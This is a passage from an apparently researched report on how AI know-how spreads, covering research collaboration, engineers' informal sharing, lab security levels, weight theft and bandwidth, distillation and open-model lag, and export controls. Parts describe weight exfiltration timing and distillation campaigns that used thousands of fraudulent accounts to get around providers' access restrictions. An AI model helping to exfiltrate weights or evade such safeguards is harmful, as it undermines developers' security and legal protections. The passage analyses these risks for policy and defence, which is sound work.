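In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) instead compare how much two countries work together with how much they would if each kept its total amount of foreign collaboration but chose its partners at random. Each collaboration has two ends, one in each country. If American researchers were at 30% of all ends and Chinese researchers at 20%, random pairing would make about $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 12\%$ of collaborations US-Chinese. An actual figure of 9% would be a shortfall, however many papers it represented.

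Their full model also preserves roughly how many partner countries each country has. It generates many random networks and expresses the gap between the real and expected numbers as

$$z = \frac{w - \langle w \rangle}{\sigma}$$

where $w$ is the actual number of joint papers, $\langle w \rangle$ the average in the random networks and $\sigma$ the standard deviation across them. They applied this to nearly 2 million AI papers. From 2000 to 2021, US-China papers grew in number but fell further and further below the expected level.

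The shortfall in any one year is weak evidence about politics, because random pairing ignores the distance and language differences between the two countries. The trend is more informative, since the distance hasn't changed. The trend also began long before the US Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018 to investigate economic espionage, so that program can't have started it.

Know-how can also travel through a third country. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel were building closer research ties with both the United States and China. If a laboratory in Toronto works with one team in Shanghai and another in Seattle, it connects the two teams, but a count of US-China papers would not show that connection.

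### Journals, conferences and addresses

A journal article can take years from the start of the project to publication, while AI conferences usually decide within months, so journals tend to reflect older collaborations. If Zhang and colleagues' split appears in publications from 2022, many of the missing partnerships would have started in 2019 to 2021, when the pandemic also stopped most travel. Some may never have begun because the researchers never met at a conference. AlShebli and colleagues also note that a Chinese government policy from 2020 encouraged scholars to publish in domestic journals, many of which foreign databases don't cover.

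Trends in cross-border research differ even among AI conferences. Li, Jin and colleagues studied papers from 13 leading AI conferences from 2000 to mid-2024. In computer vision, the share of papers with authors from more than one country reached a record 40% in 2020–2024. In machine learning, it fell sharply, and only 5% of coauthor pairs were in different countries. The United States and China accounted for about 8% of international collaborations in machine learning, compared with about 12% across all subfields.

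Li and colleagues suspect that worsening relations between the two countries caused the drop in machine learning. But that would probably have reduced joint work in computer vision too, since governments worry at least as much about that subfield, which is used for surveillance, and many of the same people work in both. Missing data could also explain why only machine learning fell. The study took its addresses from OpenAlex, and a paper looks domestic if the catalogue lacks a foreign coauthor's address. The drop needs to be checked against the papers themselves before anyone reads much into it.

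The count of joint papers also depends on how a study assigns addresses to countries. If it counts Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as American, a paper that one of the lab's engineers writes with a student at Tsinghua, also in Beijing, becomes a US-China collaboration. A paper by researchers at Stanford and in Hong Kong counts as joint US-China work only if the study includes Hong Kong in China. Li and colleagues treat Hong Kong separately, as do Gallo and colleagues. NeurIPS totals differ by seven joint papers from one year to the next, so a few such decisions could reverse the result.

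### From 2021 to now

Japanese government analysts found that joint US-China papers across all fields fell by 5% in 2021, even as international papers in general rose by 7%. But joint US-China papers in AI rose by about 3%, according to ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technology. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) put the number of these AI papers at 9,660 in 2021, five times as many as in 2010 but slightly below the 2019 peak. The ETO and Stanford findings are consistent if the number dipped in 2020. Because AI research as a whole was growing quickly, joint US-China papers probably still made up a smaller share of it than the year before.

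More recent figures are patchier, but they don't suggest that joint work has stopped. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) describes an analysis of data up to 2024 in which China was the strongest partner of AI researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union. The NeurIPS count adds one more year of growth. The split that Zhang and colleagues describe is therefore best understood as a change in the network's pattern, with many partnerships still crossing it.

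Politics explains some of the change, though it is hard to tell how much. ASPI attributes the change to the security policies that Western governments have adopted since the late 2010s, which fits the timing of the 2019 peak. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) gives more weight to China's growing ability to do research by itself. It reports that the share of China's papers with foreign coauthors fell in all 20 fields examined between 2018 and 2022, by 17.3 percentage points in psychology but only 2.7 in engineering. Policies aimed at sensitive technology should have caused a larger fall in engineering than in psychology. However, the pandemic and a general fear of investigation could have reduced collaboration in every field, so the pattern doesn't rule out a role for politics.

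Most joint papers come from outside the companies that build the leading models, so they may reveal little about how those models are trained. Stanford HAI's 2026 report lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies produced 87, universities one, and companies and universities together five. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. A professor in California can share all of the laboratory's work with a coauthor in Beijing and still not know how OpenAI trained its latest model. The professor's former student who now works at OpenAI does know, and may still be in touch with the professor.

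## Private conversation and how long a technique stays secret

An engineer at a frontier lab who hears from an old classmate at a rival company has to decide how much to share. The lab would prefer that the engineer share nothing, but engineers in other industries have often helped their competitors, sometimes with their managers' approval.

### Why steelmakers helped their competitors

Eric von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore. He interviewed managers at 11 of the roughly 40 companies that ran such mills: the four largest, six others picked at random, and Quanex. All except Quanex, which people at other firms had named as an exception, reported routinely trading proprietary know-how with other producers, some of them direct competitors. Some firms had trained a competitor's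 workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

The engineers got to know each other at conferences and elsewhere, and worked out who was good at what. When one of them had a problem, they called a suitable contact. The contact would help if the information was useful but not vital to their own firm, and if the caller seemed likely to know something worth having later. Nobody kept accounts, but a manager at Bayou Steel said that exchanges "must be reciprocal". (Most of the laser builders whom Collins interviewed also preferred to help people who had something to give back.)

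Engineers sometimes misjudged what a secret was worth. One mill earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a certain shape. It kept the method to itself for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

To explain why trading can be profitable, von Hippel supposed that two competitors each have one piece of know-how that the other doesn't. Let $R$ be what a firm earns from a piece of know-how that both firms have, and $\Delta R$ the extra it earns if the other firm doesn't have it. The table gives a firm's earnings from both pieces of know-how.

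| | The other firm shares | The other firm keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| This firm shares | $2R$ | $R$ |
| This firm keeps quiet | $2R + \Delta R$ | $R + \Delta R$ |

In a single exchange, a firm always does better by listening and saying nothing. But firms that deal with each other for years can stop helping one that never returns the favor. They then have to choose between trading regularly, which earns each of them $2R$, and keeping quiet, which earns each of them $R + \Delta R$. Trading is better for both if

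$$2R > R + \Delta R, \quad\text{or}\quad R > \Delta R$$

For example, suppose two firms each know a different trick. Each trick is worth $100,000 to each firm when both use it, and an extra $30,000 to a firm that has it alone. Each firm earns $200,000 if they trade tricks and $130,000 if they don't. If having a trick alone is instead worth an extra $400,000, each firm earns $500,000 by keeping its trick secret and still only $200,000 by trading.

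Most know-how meets the condition because any competent engineer could work it out, given time and money. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared such know-how freely but stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract. Rivals then had no time to work it out independently, so exclusive knowledge was temporarily worth much more. The engineers started sharing again after the government chose a winner.

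The model predicts that engineers at different AI labs will tell each other how to fix a common bug, but not how to build the next AI model. However, it accounts only for the firm's earnings, and engineers also have their own careers to consider. Von Hippel suggests that they may help competitors partly to make themselves attractive to other employers, though few firms would want to hire someone who gives away vital secrets.

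### Chance meetings in Silicon Valley

The steel engineers could do much of their trading by telephone once they had met. *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (Atkin, Chen and Popov, 2022) used smartphone location data from Silicon Valley in 2016 and 2017 to test whether meeting in person still matters.

They assumed a phone's owner worked in a building if the phone was there during at least 20 different hours in a month. This gave them more than 51,000 workers at 18,360 offices of companies that patent. They counted a meeting whenever workers from two buildings each spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same square about 150 meters across. For each pair of offices, they divided the number of meetings by the number that could have happened, given how many workers' phones were sending data at the time. They then compared this rate with how often the two offices cited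 each other in patent applications.

Offices whose workers met more often did cite each other more, but engineers may arrange to meet people whose patents they are already using. Atkin and colleagues therefore looked at the neighbors. If people who work near Apple keep ending up in the same restaurants and parks as people who work near Google, the layout of roads, homes and shops probably brings Apple's and Google's own workers together too. They used meetings between these neighbors to predict how often workers at the two companies would meet, leaving out:

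- neighbors whose industries had ever cited each other or did significant business together
- meetings within 5 kilometers of either company's office, since a café there might have opened to serve its staff.

They also accounted for the distance between the offices and for differences in their workers' income and education.

They estimated that a quarter fewer meetings would reduce citations by about 8%. If a quarter of office workers worked from home, meetings would fall by about 17% and citations by about 5%. A percentage change in meetings affected citations about twice as much as the same percentage change in distance.

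The phone data can't show whether anyone spoke, as Chen acknowledged in UCLA Anderson Review's *The Role of Chance Encounters in Silicon Valley Innovation*. (That article attributes the 8% drop to losing all chance encounters, but the estimate is for losing a quarter of meetings.) The study also can't show whether meetings increased total citations or only changed whom people cited.

Atkin and colleagues suspect that most of the useful encounters were between people who already knew each other, such as old colleagues waiting in line for coffee. This fits the evidence that knowledge spreads through personal ties, and suggests that living nearby keeps those ties active. But people who go to the same café because of the area's layout may also have children at the same school. Some of the effect could therefore come from lasting friendships, and friends can also share knowledge by phone.

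OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have headquarters in the area the study covered, so their staff have many chances to run into each other, while engineers in Beijing have few chances to meet them. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, claimed that anyone who wanted the labs' secrets could get them by going to a San Francisco party. That was a warning, and nobody has measured how much people give away in conversation.

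### What an insider knows

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated in May 2026 how far ahead a lab's private information puts its employees. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which Shlegeris drafted and a colleague edited, compares seeing what staff see at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic with having a crystal ball that shows everything Shlegeris will know as an outsider some months from now, including rumors. Shlegeris's best guess was that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball looked 2.5 months ahead.

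The AI company staff whom Shlegeris asked gave a similar median answer, but nobody has done a proper survey. The estimate also covers only information that helps to make AI go well. For that purpose, Shlegeris thinks the most valuable inside information is about how labs make their models safe, and the least valuable is about new algorithms. A competitor would probably rank them the other way around, so the figure doesn't measure how long training methods stay secret. Shlegeris is unusually well informed for an outsider and sometimes hears what sound like important secrets from lab researchers, so an engineer with no friends at the labs would be further behind.

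Some secrets have lasted much longer than 2.5 months. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. The method behind o1 trains a model to reason through a problem before answering, and OpenAI kept it secret for about ten months. The project already existed in November 2023, under the name Q*, and o1 came out in September 2024. People at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best balance between model size and amount of training data, before Google DeepMind published them.

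Releasing a model shows people what it can do, but not necessarily how it works. Anyone could test GPT-4 after its release, but outsiders still had to work out how OpenAI had trained o1. DeepSeek released R1 and described its training in January 2025, about four months after o1 appeared and 14 months after the first reports of Q*. Competitors may also know something long before the public does, as the Chinchilla case shows.

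Labs don't always know what their competitors know, though. Shlegeris heard that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other companies knew about its reasoning method. DeepSeek's V3 model was also much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies.

One commenter on the post had the impression that know-how passes between labs much more easily than it reaches open-source developers. The commenter believed labs had kept many trade secrets from the public, but found this hard to reconcile with how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones. Perhaps open-weight developers get a lot of help from distillation, or perhaps the secrets matter less than insiders think. Another commenter pointed out that reading a lab's results teaches someone less than running their own experiments there.

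### How RAND's experts rated the risks

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how someone might obtain a lab's algorithmic insights without permission. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The resulting list had 44 possible routes. The experts considered five levels of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state that could put 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into one operation.

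The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether an attacker could use each route and whether a lab could defend against it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale. They then compared the attack and defense scores to see where their proposed security measures were too weak or stronger than necessary.

Recruitment of staff by a foreign intelligence service was among the human routes that worried the experts most, but they also stressed ordinary carelessness, such as saying too much at a conference. They thought even the weakest attackers could benefit from what former employees know, because doing so depends more on a lab's mistakes than on an attacker's skill.

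These ratings are opinions about what could happen and don't show how often it does. Most of the experts specialized in some form of security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't report the individual scores, so readers can't tell how much higher the human routes scored than other risks.

### Keeping each secret to a few people

A lab can't stop its staff from talking, but it can limit what each of them knows through compartmentalization, which means giving people access only to the parts of its know-how they need. An employee who talks too much or leaves for a competitor can then reveal only some of the lab's methods.

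Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each designed to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. Their example is a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different data.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | How the researcher gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
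| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Asks a manager, who gets a summary from the other team's leader |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Receives an edited summary through a channel that logs and monitors every transfer |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Needs two people's approval, and receives a copy with a hidden mark that would identify its source if it leaked |
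| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Applies through an office that never sees technical content, and gets the summary by hand from a separate building |

The first two levels cost little, and the third is similar to what many defense contractors already do. At level 4, staff could work remotely only from approved places, would face strict rules on foreign travel, and would have to report certain relationships. They also couldn't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers, though a frontier lab could give them its own. Level 5 would ban remote work on sensitive methods and might require some staff to live on site. Nobody could work in two of the most secret compartments at once, which would be a serious problem in AI research because many improvements combine ideas from several teams.

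Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't estimate how much slower research would become. The experts broadly agreed that levels 4 and 5 would be expensive but disagreed about whether they were worth it. If the extra security slowed a lab's work by 20%, for example, the lab would take 15 months to do 12 months of research. Its lead would grow only if the security also delayed its competitors by more than three months over that time. A government worried about dangerous capabilities might accept the slowdown even if the lab's lead shrank.

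An edited summary may also leave out something important or mislead the reader, as the advice about electrodes misled one group of laser builders. A researcher who gets only a summary can't look through the other team's failed experiments and notice something the summary's writer thought irrelevant.

### Longer or shorter leads

Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink at first, because competition pushes labs to release models quickly. That pressure would probably keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months now. Anthropic held back its Mythos model when it was ready, but published test results a month after its staff began using it.

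The advantage could grow later if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it safely ahead. That company could keep its best models for its own researchers and sell weaker ones. Outsiders could not test the best models and might not know what they can do. California's SB 53 makes companies report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but these reports are unlikely to explain how companies train those models. The leading labs already have stronger models than any they have released, so this change may have begun.

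The same lead is also worth more when progress is faster. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a lab whose methods are 2.5 months ahead needs about 19% less computing than its competitors:

$$1 - 2^{-2.5/8} \approx 0.19$$

If the halving takes only four months, the saving is about 35%.

Keeping a model internal does less to protect the method behind it, since the people who invented the method can still describe it to a friend. They may become less willing to, though. The aerospace engineers stopped sharing before a big contract and started again afterwards. But a frontier lab is always working on its next model, so an important technique may stay too valuable to trade until it is out of date.

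If AI speeds up research at several labs at once, each will work out the others' methods sooner. Techniques will therefore probably stay secret for less time among the leading labs, which also keep hiring each other's staff. Universities, smaller companies and firms in other countries will probably have to wait longer for these techniques, unless they can learn them from the models.

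## Copied weights, open releases and distillation

Outsiders can acquire what a model has learned without meeting anyone who built it. They can download the weights if the developer has released them, steal the weights if it hasn't, or train their own model on the original model's answers, a method called distillation.

### Thirteen minutes to copy, months to train

Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and that each takes up one byte, or eight bits. The file is then one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a 10-gigabit link, which carries ten billion bits a second, takes

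$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds}$$

or a little over 13 minutes. Even at half that speed, the transfer would finish in under half an hour.

Training a model takes far longer than copying it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that its training took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. A thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 168 days for that. Whoever copies the file also avoids the developer's spending on data, staff and failed experiments.

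To run the model, the recipient does need enough chips to hold all its weights in memory at once. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its file takes up 1.56 terabytes even though most weights are stored in about half a byte. A report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips for running it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Few people who download the file own that much hardware, but they can rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. Some smaller open models fit on a single chip.

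The file also leaves out most of how the developer made the model. Each weight is the result of a huge number of small adjustments during training, and the file doesn't record the individual adjustments. Developers often publish a report alongside the weights, but Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open releases it counted included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Anyone who wanted to build a better model from scratch would have to work out most of the training method themselves.

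### From GPT-3 to Kimi K3

OpenAI published a paper about its GPT-3 model in 2020 but did not release the weights. Ben Cottier, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied how other organizations obtained similar models. He concluded that the biggest obstacle was getting enough computing power, and the second biggest was expertise, more in the engineering needed to train such a large model than in inventing new methods.

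Some smaller groups found sponsors for their computing. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, use its chips for free because it wanted someone to test them. French research agencies gave €3 million to train a model called BLOOM. Free software such as Megatron-LM also reduced the expertise they needed. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, said that a high school student could do it with this code and enough money.

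Knowing that GPT-3 worked may have helped too. Cottier's best guess was that this knowledge sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with an uncertainty range of one to 18 months.

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a model about as capable as GPT-3, to researchers who applied for it. Before that, an organization that wanted the weights of such a model generally had to train one itself. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people could qualify for access in the first year. The core teams behind the models in Cottier's study had 73 members in total, counting only the teams whose size Cottier could estimate.

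Access has since become much easier. In early 2023 Meta offered its next model, LLaMA, to researchers on the same terms, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta let the public download the next version that summer. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, Meta's Llama models were the most prominent open-weight family until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen had replaced Llama by the end of that year.

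Open models have also grown. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about 18 times as much computing as training GPT-3. Computing is still the main obstacle to building such a model, but someone who only wants to use one can now skip the training and needs just enough chips to run it.

An open release is also permanent in practice, because the developer can take down its own copy but cannot delete copies other people have already made.

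### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model gets the same kind of file as someone who downloads an open one, but the stolen model can be a frontier model that its developer has not released. In 2022 Cottier looked for real cases of outsiders stealing a trained model and found only an exercise by Microsoft's own security testers. This is weak evidence that thefts were rare, since a company may not notice a theft or may not disclose it.

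Weights are easier to guard than ideas because an engineer can explain a training method over the phone, while weights are in one large file that a lab can keep on a few closely watched machines. The lab could also limit how fast data leaves those machines. At 10 megabits a second, a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to get out, giving the lab time to notice.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a lab that wants to protect its methods must also protect its weights, because the weights reveal some of those methods. Protecting the weights depends less on protecting the methods. The researchers give the example of a lab that guards its weights against leading state agencies but protects its methods only at the second of their five levels of protection, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

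### Learning from a model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about using someone else's model as the teacher.

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. Let $p(y)$ be the probability the teacher gives to word $y$ and $q(y)$ the probability the student gives it. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

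$$L = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln q(y)$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Someone who has the teacher's weights can calculate $p$ exactly. A paying customer usually sees only the words the teacher picked, but more probable words turn up more often. The average of $-\ln q(y)$ over many answers is therefore an estimate of $L$, and the customer can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text.

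The student can have a different design from the teacher, and its developer never sees the teacher's weights or training data. But the developer still needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips, and people who know how to train it. The student also learns little about subjects its developer never asked the teacher about. It learns more from worked solutions than from bare answers, which is one reason companies try to hide the full reasoning their models produce before replying.

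### The 2026 dispute

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published by Anthropic the same month, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic called distillation itself a legitimate method but said the three companies had broken its terms of service and its rules on which regions may use Claude.

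None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. In June, Anthropic accused, in a letter seen by Reuters, operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

In September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

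On September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a large scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI said it had found related activity by more than 15,000 users, going back to July, and had traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. It also relays a report by The Information, based on anonymous sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Nobody has published technical evidence for this.

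The accusers can see what each account asked their models, but not how the answers were used. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which wouldn't be unusual for a busy customer. The accusation therefore depends on how Anthropic linked the accounts to each other and to the three companies, which outsiders can't check without its records. The accused companies know what they trained on, but have published nothing that would settle whether it included these answers.

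The figures do give a rough idea of how the answers could have been used. If the average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. That is only 0.3% of the 11 trillion that Hugging Face used to train its small SmolLM3 model, so the exchanges could not have replaced the main stage of training. They could have been very useful afterwards, when developers use much smaller amounts of carefully chosen text to teach a model to reason, write code and use tools.

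### Whether distillation breaks the law

No American court has decided whether it is illegal to distill a competitor's model without permission. The litigator Sarah Tishler sets out the arguments in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Copyright law may not apply, because the student model imitates the teacher's behavior and needn't reproduce any particular text. Trade-secret law protects a model's weights, but it lets people buy a product and study how it works. A company that pays for access to a model and trains its own model on the answers can argue that it is doing just that.

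The counterargument is that the developer sold answers to questions and deliberately held back the model itself. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic also agree not to use the outputs to build competing models. Breaking that promise is a breach of contract, but it's an open question whether it also turns lawful study into trade secret theft.

The most relevant precedent is a 2020 case, *Compulife v. Newman*. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be an improper way to acquire a trade secret, even though no single quote was secret, because no human could have collected so many. A court could apply the same reasoning to millions of automated questions to a model. But the comparison isn't exact, because the insurance quotes came straight from the owner's database, whereas a model's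 answers would be used to train something new.

Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI, an American company, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice. Checking a model against a competitor's answers can look the same from outside as training it on them, since both involve sending many questions and saving the replies.

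Even a clear ruling would probably have little effect in China because, as Tishler points out, so much of the conduct takes place outside the United States. It could also come too late. If a company distills a closed model and releases the student's weights, thousands of others may build on them without knowing where the student's abilities came from. American law holds a company liable for using a stolen trade secret only if it knew or had reason to know about the theft, and Tishler thinks it's unclear how that rule would apply to a file anyone can download.

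### How far behind open models are

OPT-175B came out two years after GPT-3. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, and this gap is a rough measure of how quickly know-how spreads by all routes combined.

Let $O(t)$ be the best score of any open-weight model available on day $t$, and $C(s)$ the best score that any publicly available closed model had reached by day $s$. The lag is the time since a closed model first did as well:

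$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{s : C(s) \ge O(t)\}$$

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag of open-weight models from a general index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. It grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the result depends a good deal on the measurement date.

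In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag about twice as long, based on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. The table lists both figures with three others: Raschka's figure for the lag of the best American open model, an estimate from Mozilla's report and an average from Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*.

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Lag |
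|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability, daily average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |

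Raschka's three months and Barry's six to seven differ partly because of timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not out in October, so Barry's leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, published a general index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and GLM-5.3 scored 32. The cybersecurity lag may therefore have shrunk when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, but this depends on how good the model is at cybersecurity.

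Open models may lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability, but that figure covers an earlier period and uses a more generous rule, which treats an open model as level with closed ones until a closed model is significantly better.

Raschka's rule wouldn't have changed the cybersecurity result much. GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list closed models that scored 162 and 165 in April, about six months earlier. They also warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

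How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers, the best open model's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new tests were also harder, so the use of private material may not explain all of the increase.

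All these estimates leave out models that labs haven't released. If a lab finishes a model two months before releasing it, an open model that appears to be three months behind is five months behind what that lab could do. A lab can therefore shorten the measured lag by delaying its releases.

### Why the lag can't show which route closed the gap

A short lag shows that know-how is spreading quickly or that competitors are good at finding things out for themselves, but it doesn't show which. The table gives two hypothetical companies that both match a frontier model three months after its release.

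| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Months needed without outside help | 15 | 6 |
| Months saved by published research | 6 | 2 |
| Months saved by hiring | 1 | 1 |
| Months saved by distillation | 5 | 0 |
| Lag in months | 3 | 3 |

If the frontier lab blocked all distillation, Company A's lag would grow to eight months and Company B's would stay at three. Nobody could predict this difference from the lag alone. In practice, the months saved wouldn't simply add up, because a company with experienced staff gets more out of the same distilled answers.

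Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell how much each route contributed to a model. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said that distillation alone seemed unable to explain its results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis credited a small, very talented team and noted that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. The newsletter Interconnects judged that unauthorized distillation contributed relatively little, if anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

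Mowshowitz also thought that Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training than in the main one. Distillation would produce that pattern, because another model's answers are most useful in the later stages, but so would a shortage of chips, because the main stage usually needs the most computing. All four were judging from outside, and even Moonshot might struggle to say how much time any one source of help saved.

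Seeing what happens when one route closes would be more informative. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If distillation from Claude had been essential, Chinese models should have fallen further behind in the months that followed. But Anthropic can count only the collection it detects, and according to IBTimes UK, the Chinese labs reportedly turned to OpenAI's models, which were less well defended. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which set Raschka's three-month figure, is said to be one of the resulting models. A test of how much distillation matters would require all the leading labs to block it at about the same time, while hiring, publication and chip supply stayed roughly the same for long enough to see the effect.

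## What export controls on AI cover and where they stop

The leading labs are unlikely to close a route together as an experiment, but governments can restrict some routes by law. Their main tool is the export control, which requires a license to send a listed item abroad. Export controls work best for physical goods that pass through customs. They work less well for a trained model, which is a file that someone can send abroad in minutes, or a training recipe, which an engineer can memorize and take to another country.

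### How American export law works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this authority covers everything in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology.

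Most covered items don't need a license. The bureau keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a code that determines which destinations require a license. Covered items that aren't on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99, which can go to most of the world without one. Before November 2026, advanced AI chips needed a license for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one anywhere in the world if the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China. The bureau can also name particular organizations on an Entity List, or require a license for uses such as weapons work.

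Exports include files sent abroad as well as physical goods. If a lab in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, or explains it even in conversation, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. So a lab that needs a license to send a design to Beijing also needs one to discuss it with a Chinese engineer in California on a work visa. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

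A separate set of limits applies to what Americans do, even if they export nothing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate certain high-risk activities of US persons, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The bureau's regulations cover work anywhere in the world on nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and certain foreign military intelligence. Since 2022 they have also covered helping some plants in China make advanced chips. Training a commercial language model isn't among the listed activities, so an American who joins a Chinese AI company doesn't normally break these rules just by taking the job.

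### Published work and fundamental research

The regulations don't apply to information that anyone can get and pass on without restriction, whether from a library, an open conference or a website. They also don't cover what universities teach in their regular courses. A researcher can send an unpublished manuscript or dataset to a foreign coauthor or journal editor, as long as the researcher intends to make it public.

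Fundamental research is exempt for similar reasons. The regulations define it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared, and on which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. The exemption depends on whether the researchers intend to publish, so a finding comes under the regulations once a company decides to keep it secret.

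Export controls can therefore reach almost none of the joint university research described earlier. They can reach a frontier lab's secret training methods, but secrecy alone doesn't create a license requirement. The Commerce Department would normally have to list the methods first, and it would have trouble describing them without revealing them or covering much of computer science.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

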